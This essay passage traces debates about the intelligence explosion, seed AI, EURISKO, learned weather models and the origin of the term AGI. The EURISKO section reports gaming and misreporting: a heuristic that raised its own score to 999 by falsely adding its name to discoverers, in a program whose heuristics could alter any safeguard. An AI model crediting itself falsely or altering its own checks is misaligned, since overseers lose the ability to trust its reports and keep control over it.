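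A forecaster can use a weather model to simulate what would happen if the sea were two degrees warmer, in far more detail than any human could imagine. But the forecaster has to think of the question and act on the answer. The model has one of the abilities in Vinge's argument, very fast simulation, but it can't decide what is worth simulating.

Alexander Chislenko, one of the 13 people who commented on Vinge's writings for Hanson, doubted that more computing would keep improving results even within a single field. He thought some problems are solved once they get a certain amount of computing, while others show increasing returns. For a third group, such as improving the accuracy of weather forecasts, he thought more resources had already stopped helping.

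He was wrong about the weather. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that useful forecasts had been reaching about one day further ahead every decade, thanks to better observations and science as well as faster computers. But his remark does reflect a real limit, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting conditions grow. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately adds only two days of useful forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

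Chislenko also made a more general argument. He wrote that if people could now model the intelligence of a small insect, and in forty years had a million times the memory and speed, they would get only "a lot of very fast insects". To get anything better, they would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or some automatic process would have to evolve. The laptop that repeated ENIAC's mistakes in 30 milliseconds is a small example.

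Chislenko also complained that people tend to fix on whichever trend is currently strongest. Vinge agreed in his reply, but he thought hardware deserved special attention because it was plausibly connected with superhuman intelligence. Neither of them settled how strong that connection was.

### Moravec on what supercomputers were for

Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 100 trillion instructions a second to match the human brain. He compared the human retina with robot vision programs and estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. He then multiplied that figure by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could run a few trillion instructions a second.

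These machines were therefore within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He saw no reason to tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to make one imitation human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Supercomputers were needed for scientific calculations, "mostly physical simulations", that nothing cheaper could do. AI would have to wait until the same power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

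Moravec recalled that in earlier decades most supercomputers had been at nuclear weapons laboratories or the National Security Agency, and that even the national weather service had made do with cheaper ones. AI researchers had fallen much further behind. According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), they used machines similar to those of weapons physicists and meteorologists in the early 1960s, but were struggling with old hardware by the 1970s.

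Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether hardware was what held AI back. Moravec's examples, such as chess and image analysis, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines would not necessarily fix. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge. He admitted that if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, something else would hold them back.

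Moravec's paper also contains an answer to Chislenko's point about insects. He observed that more computing power changes how people write programs as well as how fast the programs run. When ordinary computers performed about 10 million instructions a second, programs for reading printed text used rules that people had written for the parts of each letter. At 100 million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. On this view, a researcher with a million times the power could do more than run the same insect faster, because methods that were once far too slow would become practical.

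Moravec discussed weather models in a passage on why people see minds in some machines and not in others. The repetitive arithmetic of a weather simulation produces snowstorms and tornadoes that would be hard to predict from the arithmetic alone. "We rarely call it intelligence," he wrote. He thought people described a machine in mental terms when it was meaningful and surprising in the way a good chess player is. A simulated tornado is surprising, but people can already describe it in terms of wind and pressure, so they don't need to talk about plans or insight.

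This explains what people say, but it makes intelligence depend heavily on the observer. As with Deep Blue, the program's narrow scope is a firmer reason to deny that it was intelligent, and is also why the size of the computer didn't matter. Deep Blue's special chips were useful only for chess, but the British Meteorological Office's Cray was a general-purpose machine. It could have run a chess program, or an artificial mind if anyone had known how to write one.

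### Searle's rainstorm

A simulated storm was already a standard example in a different argument, about whether a program could have a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to really understand. He argued that a program only manipulates symbols according to their form, and that a brain must have physical powers that such a program lacks.

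The usual reply is that simulating some things is the same as doing them. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated addition gives a real sum and a simulated chess player makes real moves, so the question is whether understanding is more like rain or addition. Hofstadter added that wetness depends on where one stands, since a simulated storm would drench simulated people, and that anyone looking for water in the computer room is looking in the wrong place. David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), offered a more exact test. If a property depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, then a simulation that reproduces this organisation will have the property too. Wetness fails the test because it depends on what the parts are made of. Chalmers argued that the mind passes it, which Searle denied.

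Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on whether a simulated mind understands anything in Searle's sense. A weather model produces no rain, but its forecast is real information that people can use to decide whether to evacuate a town. Similarly, if a simulated engineer designed a better chip, people could manufacture it.

### Weather models that learn

Since the early 2020s, researchers have built weather models that use neural networks instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the record, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across decades of weather records. To make a forecast, the trained network predicts the next state,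 then repeatedly uses its latest prediction as the starting point for another.

In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Willson and colleagues (2023) described GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network that was one of the first learned weather models to rival the best physical models. It learned from 39 years of weather records. It forecasts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which it finishes in under a minute on a single specialised chip. It was more accurate than the European Centre's leading physical model on about 90 per cent of the measures compared.

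Weather services adopted the method quickly. The European Centre began running its own learned model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physical one, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a set of learned global models that December. NOAA reported that one of them used about 0.3 per cent of the computing of its physical counterpart, and that this first version predicted tropical storm tracks better at longer range but storm strength less well. Forecasters therefore entered 2026 using both kinds of model, and the learned ones still relied on the physical ones. Most learned models are trained on reconstructions of past weather made partly with a physical model, and their forecasts usually start from an estimate of the present atmosphere made in the same way.

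Physicists wrote the equations in older weather models, but GraphCast learned its patterns from data. In 1998 Vinge suggested watching for a similar shift as a sign that the Singularity was probably on its way: engineers would stop getting results from powerful hardware through deterministic software engineering and turn to less predictable, "biological" methods. Training a neural network fits this description fairly well. But a learned weather model is still narrow, so Vinge's sign can appear in a program that is nowhere near general intelligence.

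A weather model that learns from data can be narrower in one respect than a model based on physics. The laws of physics hold for weather that has never occurred, and scientists have adapted physical models of the Earth's atmosphere to simulate Mars. A network can draw only on the records it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh, Zand and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest tropical storms from a network's training data and then tested it on storms of the highest category. It consistently underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, however, the network partly compensated with what it had learned from other basins. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of past storms, but what it learned was still limited to storms.

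Some learned models can forecast more than the weather. Bodnar, Bruinsma, Lucic and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for the Earth system*, trained a network called Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. With a smaller amount of further training for each task, it could also forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. No physical weather model can learn a new subject from examples in this way. Aurora is broader than its predecessors but still narrow, because people chose each task and supplied the data for it, and all the tasks concern the air and the sea.

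## What would a machine need in order to improve itself?

Aurora could learn to forecast ocean waves after training on the weather, but nothing it learned about waves would help anyone design a better network. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can help design a better one. This difference separates his ultraintelligent machine from chess engines and weather models more clearly than any theory of thinking does.

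### Good's argument, step by step

Good's two premises are that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of those activities. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it. Since those people built an ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one, unless no better machine is possible. The new machine is an even better designer, so the step can repeat.

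The argument starts only after people have designed the first such machine, which would be very hard. Good believed that they would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. It is difficult to deny that the machine, once designed, could use this knowledge at least as well as they could.

Good's two premises support a succession of better machines, but each machine could be better than the last by a smaller and smaller amount. The premises therefore do not establish that intelligence would rise quickly or by a large amount.

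### Seed AI

Yudkowsky hoped to start the process with a program much less capable than Good's machine. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected it to be "initially dumber than human". In November 1999 he told the Extropians list that he had invented the term "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the overall plan for how its parts work together. It would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to make new hardware quickly with nanotechnology.

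Matt Gingell objected in September that anyone who wrote a program able to understand and improve itself in a novel and open-ended way would already have solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky replied, "Precisely," and described the whole problem of seed AI as writing a program that can represent, notice, understand and improve both its component code and its overall design "in an open-ended way".

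A program can improve its own code without being able to redesign itself. An optimising compiler, for example, translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and looks for faster instructions that do the same job. A programmer can run such a compiler on its own code and get a faster compiler. But running the faster compiler on the same code produces the same compiler again, because it uses the same methods, only more quickly.

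In September 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that he expected a seed AI to behave unlike anything in nature because it would optimise itself, whereas human beings were shaped by evolution, a separate process. He thought that even people who took control of their own genes would be in a very different position from a seed AI.

Hanson answered that cultures already work on themselves, since a society can change what adults teach the young. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had raised human intelligence, which had raised culture and population, but that intelligence had not increased itself. His reply depends on counting only what a brain can do unaided as intelligence. Thinking produced writing and arithmetic, which make people better at thinking, and Hanson had already pointed out that even tests designed to measure individual intelligence showed it increasing over time.

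In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote his contrast as an equation, y′ = P(y), where y is a machine's level of ability and y′ is how fast that level rises. The machine's rate of improvement therefore depends on its current ability rather than on an outside process such as evolution. He offered the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

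Even if an AI did follow the equation, how fast its ability grew would depend on P. If P(y) is proportional to y, ability grows exponentially. If it is proportional to y², ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If it is proportional to 1/y, the machine keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

### How much each improvement has to return

Suppose a machine's first improvement adds 10 points to its ability, and each later improvement adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain approaches 10 ÷ (1 − *r*) without passing it. For example, if *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 points. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

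| *r* | Total after 10 improvements | Total after 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

When *r* is 0.5, every machine designs a better successor, as Good's argument requires, but there is no explosion. His argument also needs a premise about the size of the gains.

*Singularity Analysis*, the 1998 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined Deep Blue joined to Kasparov, describes a machine by its intelligence, its computing power and its efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. Over a few months the power hardly changes, so the machine can progress only by using its intelligence to make its code more efficient, which raises its intelligence and lets it improve the code further. The machine reaches a bottleneck when a gain in intelligence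 produces almost no gain in efficiency. At what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point", each gain leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the reaction going. In the step model, *r* is close to 0 at a bottleneck and at least 1 at the Transcend Point.

For a chess engine, *r* is about zero. If Hsu and his colleagues had made Deep Blue 10 points better at chess, it would have been no better at designing chips or writing evaluation functions, and the next 10 points would have taken them at least as much work. A more accurate weather model is no better at programming either. AlphaZero is a more complicated case because its improved play gave it better games to learn from. But people had written its learning method, and getting better at chess did not enable it to write a better one.

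The chip simulators that Damien Sullivan described contributed to their own successors, but engineers supplied the ideas. So *r* for the program alone was close to zero, even though engineers and programs together had kept up exponential growth for decades.

Each step in the model is one improvement, however long it takes. If *r* is 1 and every improvement takes a year, the machine gains a steady 10 points a year, which is not an explosion. In his symposium on Vinge, Hanson described the assumptions that do produce one. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, and assume that the next 1 per cent is no harder to find. If the first improvement takes 100 days, the second takes about 99 and the third about 98, so infinitely many fit into 10,100 days, or less than 28 years. Hanson did not believe that the task stays equally hard.

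### EURISKO

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on it in 1976, after his earlier program, AM, had stalled. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat had given AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. By altering and combining concepts, AM arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics were suited to sets, and its discoveries about numbers did not lead to better heuristics.

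Lenat therefore designed EURISKO to work on its heuristics too. It stored every concept and every heuristic in the same form, as a unit with labelled slots for details such as its definition, its conditions and its worth on a scale up to 1,000, so one heuristic could examine and alter another. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, gives the example of a heuristic called H12. It had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had succeeded many times. EURISKO made a version of H12 with "or" in place of "and" in the test for when it might apply. The new version passed the test far more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and permanently kept the one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

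EURISKO became known for winning a tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, and the player chooses about 50 features for each. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then simulated some 10,000 battles, which took much of its 1,300 hours of computing. After each battle it compared the two fleets, generated rules that would have favoured the winner, and used those rules to design the next fleets.

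EURISKO started from a fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most human players brought to the tournament in July 1981, and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire and its opponent lost 19 out of 20. Most opponents surrendered within minutes. Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

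The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week in advance. Many of EURISKO's designs were now illegal or useless, but it had also formed a more general principle, that the best choice in Traveller is usually nearly but not quite extreme. Such principles helped it quickly design a very different fleet, fast and without armour, and it won again. The second victory is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because what the program had learned in one year made it quicker at designing fleets in the next.

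Every morning, Lenat read through the program's results from the night, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He put the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and thought that neither could have won alone. Outsiders could not check this estimate without the source code, which was still unavailable when Yudkowsky wrote about the program in 2000. Because some of the gain from each round came from Lenat, the program's own *r* was lower than its record suggests.

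EURISKO was much less successful when it worked on its own code. Lenat had stored its control procedure in editable units so that the program could improve it, but doing so "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. EURISKO found that it could often replace one test for equality with a faster one, and it made the change throughout its code. A few of these replacements helped, but most were errors. Lenat concluded that a large program has thousands of parts in a kind of unstable balance, so a random change will probably break it.

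The program also had to judge its own improvements, and one heuristic gained credit it had not earned. Its worth rose to 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat at first could not understand why. He found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could alter any of the code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it. A machine that improves itself therefore needs a test of improvement that it can't pass by changing the score. Such a test is easy to arrange for a war game and much harder for intelligence in general.

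In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. If *r* is zero for a chess engine, it was probably above zero for EURISKO, since some of the program's new rules helped it find others. But *r* was evidently below 1, because the gains ran out.

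### Would the easy gains run out?

Hanson thought that any machine would run out of easy, large improvements. People try those first, he argued, so the harder problems that remain offset the benefit of being smarter. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable concepts early, and further years of study add less. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet progress in chips had not accelerated, because chips had become harder to design. He also noted that the whole world economy grows together, mostly through many small improvements, and asked why one isolated machine should find a long series of large ones.

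In the model, Hanson's point means that *r* falls as the machine improves. Suppose *r* starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.1 after each improvement. The gains rise from 10 to 15, 21 and 27, peak at about 36, and then shrink to nothing. They total about 274 points. The early gains look just like an explosion. Whether 274 points is modest or enormous depends on how the points compare with human ability, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could know.

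Yudkowsky expected *r* to move in jumps. He argued that evolution and the history of AI both consist of "breakthroughs and bottlenecks", in which a fundamental advance allows a series of further gains before progress slows until the next such advance. He also thought a machine was unlikely to improve at a moderate pace, because each gain is either large enough to sustain the process or not. The table supports him to the extent that a small increase in *r*, from 0.9 to 1.1, removes the 100-point limit.

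Hanson replied that if AI had advanced through half a dozen big insights, Yudkowsky could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He added that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO. Lenat believed that researchers had found most of the big insights and now had to collect a vast number of small pieces of knowledge. He was doing this in Cyc, a database of common sense.

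Yudkowsky answered that a big insight can be short and still hard to grasp, and gave the example of general relativity, which can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. He then summarized the insight behind each of five AI systems in one sentence each. For EURISKO, he wrote that heuristics which apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He wrote "Lenat's wrong" about the lesson Lenat had drawn, and pointed out that Cyc had failed to meet its major goals.

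Lenat's paper supports Hanson's view of EURISKO. Lenat had assumed in 1976 that he could treat heuristics just like mathematical concepts, but "time after time, the results were terrible." Each heuristic consisted mainly of two large pieces of code, and altering them almost always produced useless rules. Over six years he divided the code into many small, labelled parts, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, alterations often made sense. He had the big insight at the start, but it did not work until he had made many smaller improvements. However, Cyc's failures do not show that small pieces of knowledge were unimportant, and EURISKO's difficulties do not rule out a later insight that could raise *r* above 1. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this in 2008.

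### Why had human minds not done it already?

Max More objected that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to make anyone fundamentally smarter. He saw no reason why a machine at the same level should do better. The machine might think faster than a person, but a community of researchers can also get through more work by dividing it up, and the machine would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought faster thinking would not make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence.

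Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection raised in the symposium. He replied that a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's speed, and that "the brain doesn't self-enhance". Genes direct how a brain wires itself, and the resulting person can't rewrite the wiring. A program could read and change its own code, so the human record did not show what it would achieve.

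This reply explains why people have not redesigned their brains, but a machine needs more than access to its code to improve itself. EURISKO could read and change nearly all of its own code, and its changes to the control procedure always caused bugs. A human-level machine might understand itself no better than a neuroscientist understands the brain. But if people had written such a machine, some of them would know a good deal about how to make a mind, and the machine could learn it from them. More's evidence comes from a time when nobody had that knowledge.

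Yudkowsky also thought that the outcome might depend on how much hardware the first machine needed. Its code might be so inefficient that it used a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then made its code as efficient as a brain, it could do the same thinking on 1 per cent of its hardware, leaving the rest free. Alternatively, people might write a very efficient program that reached human level on a tenth of a brain's power. That machine would have little left to improve and no spare hardware, and might stay at human level while computers doubled in power two or three times. Yudkowsky guessed that it would break through within ten years. This overlapped with the short end of More's forecast, which was that large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

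### Is general intelligence necessary?

A machine that excelled at AI research but did everything else badly would be narrow, but its *r* could be above 1. In September 1998 Yudkowsky listed assumptions that arguments for a Singularity usually draw on, including that people could write software more intelligent than humans "at least in the domain of computer design or efficient software". His later plan also began with a narrow system. He called source code "the natural domain of AI" and proposed a free, open-source AI that would help people find and fix software errors before anyone developed it into a seed AI.

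This is doubtful because AI research involves so much. Making a program run faster is a fairly narrow task, but the gains can soon run out, as the compiler example shows. Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, because a program has to understand its own design to give itself new abilities. Without that understanding, it can only make its existing methods more efficient. He thought EURISKO had stalled because it lacked a similar skill and could not program itself to work in a new domain. Lenat had to type in the 146 concepts before it could design any ships.

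A program also needs a way to test whether a new design is better. Lenat wrote that a field suits automated discovery only if the program can carry out experiments or simulate them, and that a simulation limits what the program can discover. A program that experimented in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. AI research has an advantage because a computer can build and run a new program without simulating anything. The remaining difficulty is choosing the tests. A machine that tested its designs only on programming problems would tend to produce better programmers, and it might not detect that they were worse at everything else.

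Those better programmers might still write a program that could learn languages, physics and chess. The process would then produce general intelligence without needing it at the start. By 2026, when AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research, this had become a practical possibility to watch for. A specialist of this kind could set off an intelligence explosion without meeting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, provided one of its successors did.

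## How did "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" become the names for the two sides?

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky broadly agreed about which machines they meant but had no common name for them. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines, Vinge about superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky about seed AI and "transhuman AI". The terms most people use now, "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), began to spread after 2002, when two researchers needed a title for a book.

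### Strong and weak AI

Searle had already distinguished "strong AI" from "weak AI" in the 1980 paper that discusses a simulated rainstorm. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI, which he named in order to argue against it, is the view that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things.

Searle was asking whether a program has a mind, which is a different question from how many kinds of problem it can handle. A machine that could do every job people do without understanding any of it would be an AGI, but strong AI could still be false. Strong AI would be true if a program had the mind of a mouse, even though that program could not design a computer.

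Kurzweil nevertheless used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and one of the book's two editors, explains two problems with "strong AI". Searle had already given the term another meaning, and its usual opposite was "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, a rather strong chess player.

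### One phrase, invented twice

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, which self-replicating molecular machines or advanced AI could upset. A country that used either to automate its whole arms industry could expand its arsenal very quickly, so evenly matched rivals would feel pressure to start building first.

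People who argue about the original meaning of AGI still cite Gubrud's definition, which a forum user called mindcrime quotes at length. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. They had to be able to replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine or a factory to flying an aeroplane, but they did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. A narrow system would be less likely to create the danger he described, because an arms industry that still needs people for some of its work can grow only as fast as it finds them.

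Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. Goertzel heard about it only years later, although the two men worked near each other in Maryland. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed some friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it better than the alternatives.

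Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, remembers this differently. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss together. Goertzel has also said in an interview that the suggestion came from either Legg or Voss. The friends discussed the title by email, so each may be remembering a different part of the conversation.

Goertzel thought the name "artificial general intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", or general intelligence, in psychology. Psychologists use this term for whatever explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He also saw a problem with each word. "Artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real system is completely general, and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

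### What the book called narrow

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI as systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. They also asked for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. The problem-solving requirement is close to what the early Singularity writers meant by general intelligence. The self-understanding requirement resembles the model of itself that Yudkowsky had said Deep Blue lacked.

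In the preface, the editors contrasted this work with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars. They thought most AI research of the time was of this kind. They also rejected "human-level intelligence", a name some academic workshops had begun to use. People are much better at some tasks than at others, so it is hard to say what "human level" means for a machine that works quite differently.

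The editors' list does not include weather models. Chess programs counted as AI because AI researchers had developed their methods, whereas weather models belonged to meteorology. "Narrow AI" therefore covered chess programs but not weather models, although the Singularity writers had excluded both. The term began to cover weather models when researchers trained neural networks to forecast the weather.

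The editors also classified research by its aim. They counted a project as AGI research if it explicitly tried to engineer general intelligence in the short term, whether or not it produced anything general. A project aimed at a single task didn't qualify, even if it discovered a general method.

Several chapters concerned machines that would improve themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. The proof requirement is a strict answer to the problem Lenat had met in EURISKO, where heuristics could get credit for results they had not produced. But it may be very hard to prove that a useful change would help, so such a machine might rarely change anything. Yudkowsky also contributed a long chapter.

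### A field with its own name

The name "artificial general intelligence" helped researchers whose ambitions had become unfashionable. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term was an attempt to return to the field's original goal, after projects such as Deep Blue made some researchers feel that their colleagues were focusing too much on single tasks.

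The researchers held their first AGI conference in 2008, and later had a journal and a society too. At the conference, they could present designs for whole minds to people who thought such designs worthwhile. Elsewhere, a new program usually had to beat existing ones at some standard task, and Voss and Jovanović expect early AGI systems to do very badly in such comparisons. But a sympathetic audience is less likely to insist on the practical tests that Finney had thought large designs needed.

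Voss and Jovanović warn of a "narrow AI trap". A team that wants to build general intelligence is under pressure to show results soon, and the quickest way is for the programmers to solve the problem themselves and write their solution into the program. The program then performs well because of the programmers' intelligence, as with Deep Blue's evaluation function. AGI researchers were under the same pressure, and Goertzel and Pennachin's chapter about their own system, Novamente, ends with an appendix on using it to find patterns in biological data.

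Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that AGI was "a pejorative". She thought the term arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She also pointed out that many supposedly narrow projects, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. This is a strong objection to judging research by its aim, but a weaker one to distinguishing narrow systems from general ones, because Deep Blue remained narrow whatever later researchers learned from game-playing programs.

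### A formula for generality

Legg soon tried to define "general" exactly. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of intelligence, reduced them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that description into a formula.

In their scheme, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. An environment responds to each action with new information and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess. An agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward, and the scheme includes only environments where this total cannot exceed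 1.

The formula for the agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the agent's score in that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

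Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. Most people regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

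If there were only three environments, A, B and C, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two specialists joined together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Like the specialist in C, Deep Blue does extremely well in one complicated environment and badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a very simple learning program that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best action.

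The third and fourth rows show that the measure does not reward breadth alone. The specialist in A scores almost as high as the generalist because A is so simple, and would score higher if the generalist scored 0.5 everywhere. The two joined specialists easily outscore the generalist, although they may be unable to learn anything new.

Good's argument depends on a single activity, designing better machines. Legg and Hutter's formula gives this task very little weight because it is complicated, so an agent could get a high total without being any good at it. Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

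Nobody can calculate an agent's exact total, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore presented their formula as a definition, not a test. A practical test has to sample environments and approximate K. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this is not straightforward.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten would divide it by 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because the problems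 that matter most to people don't necessarily have the shortest descriptions.

Legg and Hutter replied to Searle that if understanding affects what an agent can do, their measure already reflects it, and if it has no effect, it does not matter for their purpose. They gave the same reply about a machine that finds its answers in an impossibly large table. Their measure therefore depends only on how well an agent performs across environments, whatever method it uses.

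### Bees, beavers and kludges

By 2011 the Singularity writers had adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) called AGI the emerging term for "real" AI and identified generality as what existing programs lacked. They compared those programs with animals such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal can learn the other's skill, but a person can learn both by watching. They claimed only that human intelligence is much more widely applicable than that of other animals, not that it is completely general.

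They thought this made general systems a different kind of safety problem. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could be confident the moves would tend to win games. A general system would act in situations its designers had never imagined. The designers could not list the right behaviour for each situation, so they would have to specify it by its consequences, for example by requiring that the system's actions not harm people. The system would then have to foresee those consequences itself.

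In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered the complaint that AGI was too vague to discuss in *What is AGI?*. The essay defines general intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals efficiently across many domains, and says people often associate it with applying what is learned in one domain to another. It describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs and is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. People's abilities are uneven too, but MIRI did not count the Kludge AI as general because it would not necessarily be able to transfer its learning or solve an unfamiliar problem. Legg and Hutter's formula is more lenient, as the joined specialists in the table show.

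MIRI also listed four possible tests, in what it took to be increasing order of difficulty:

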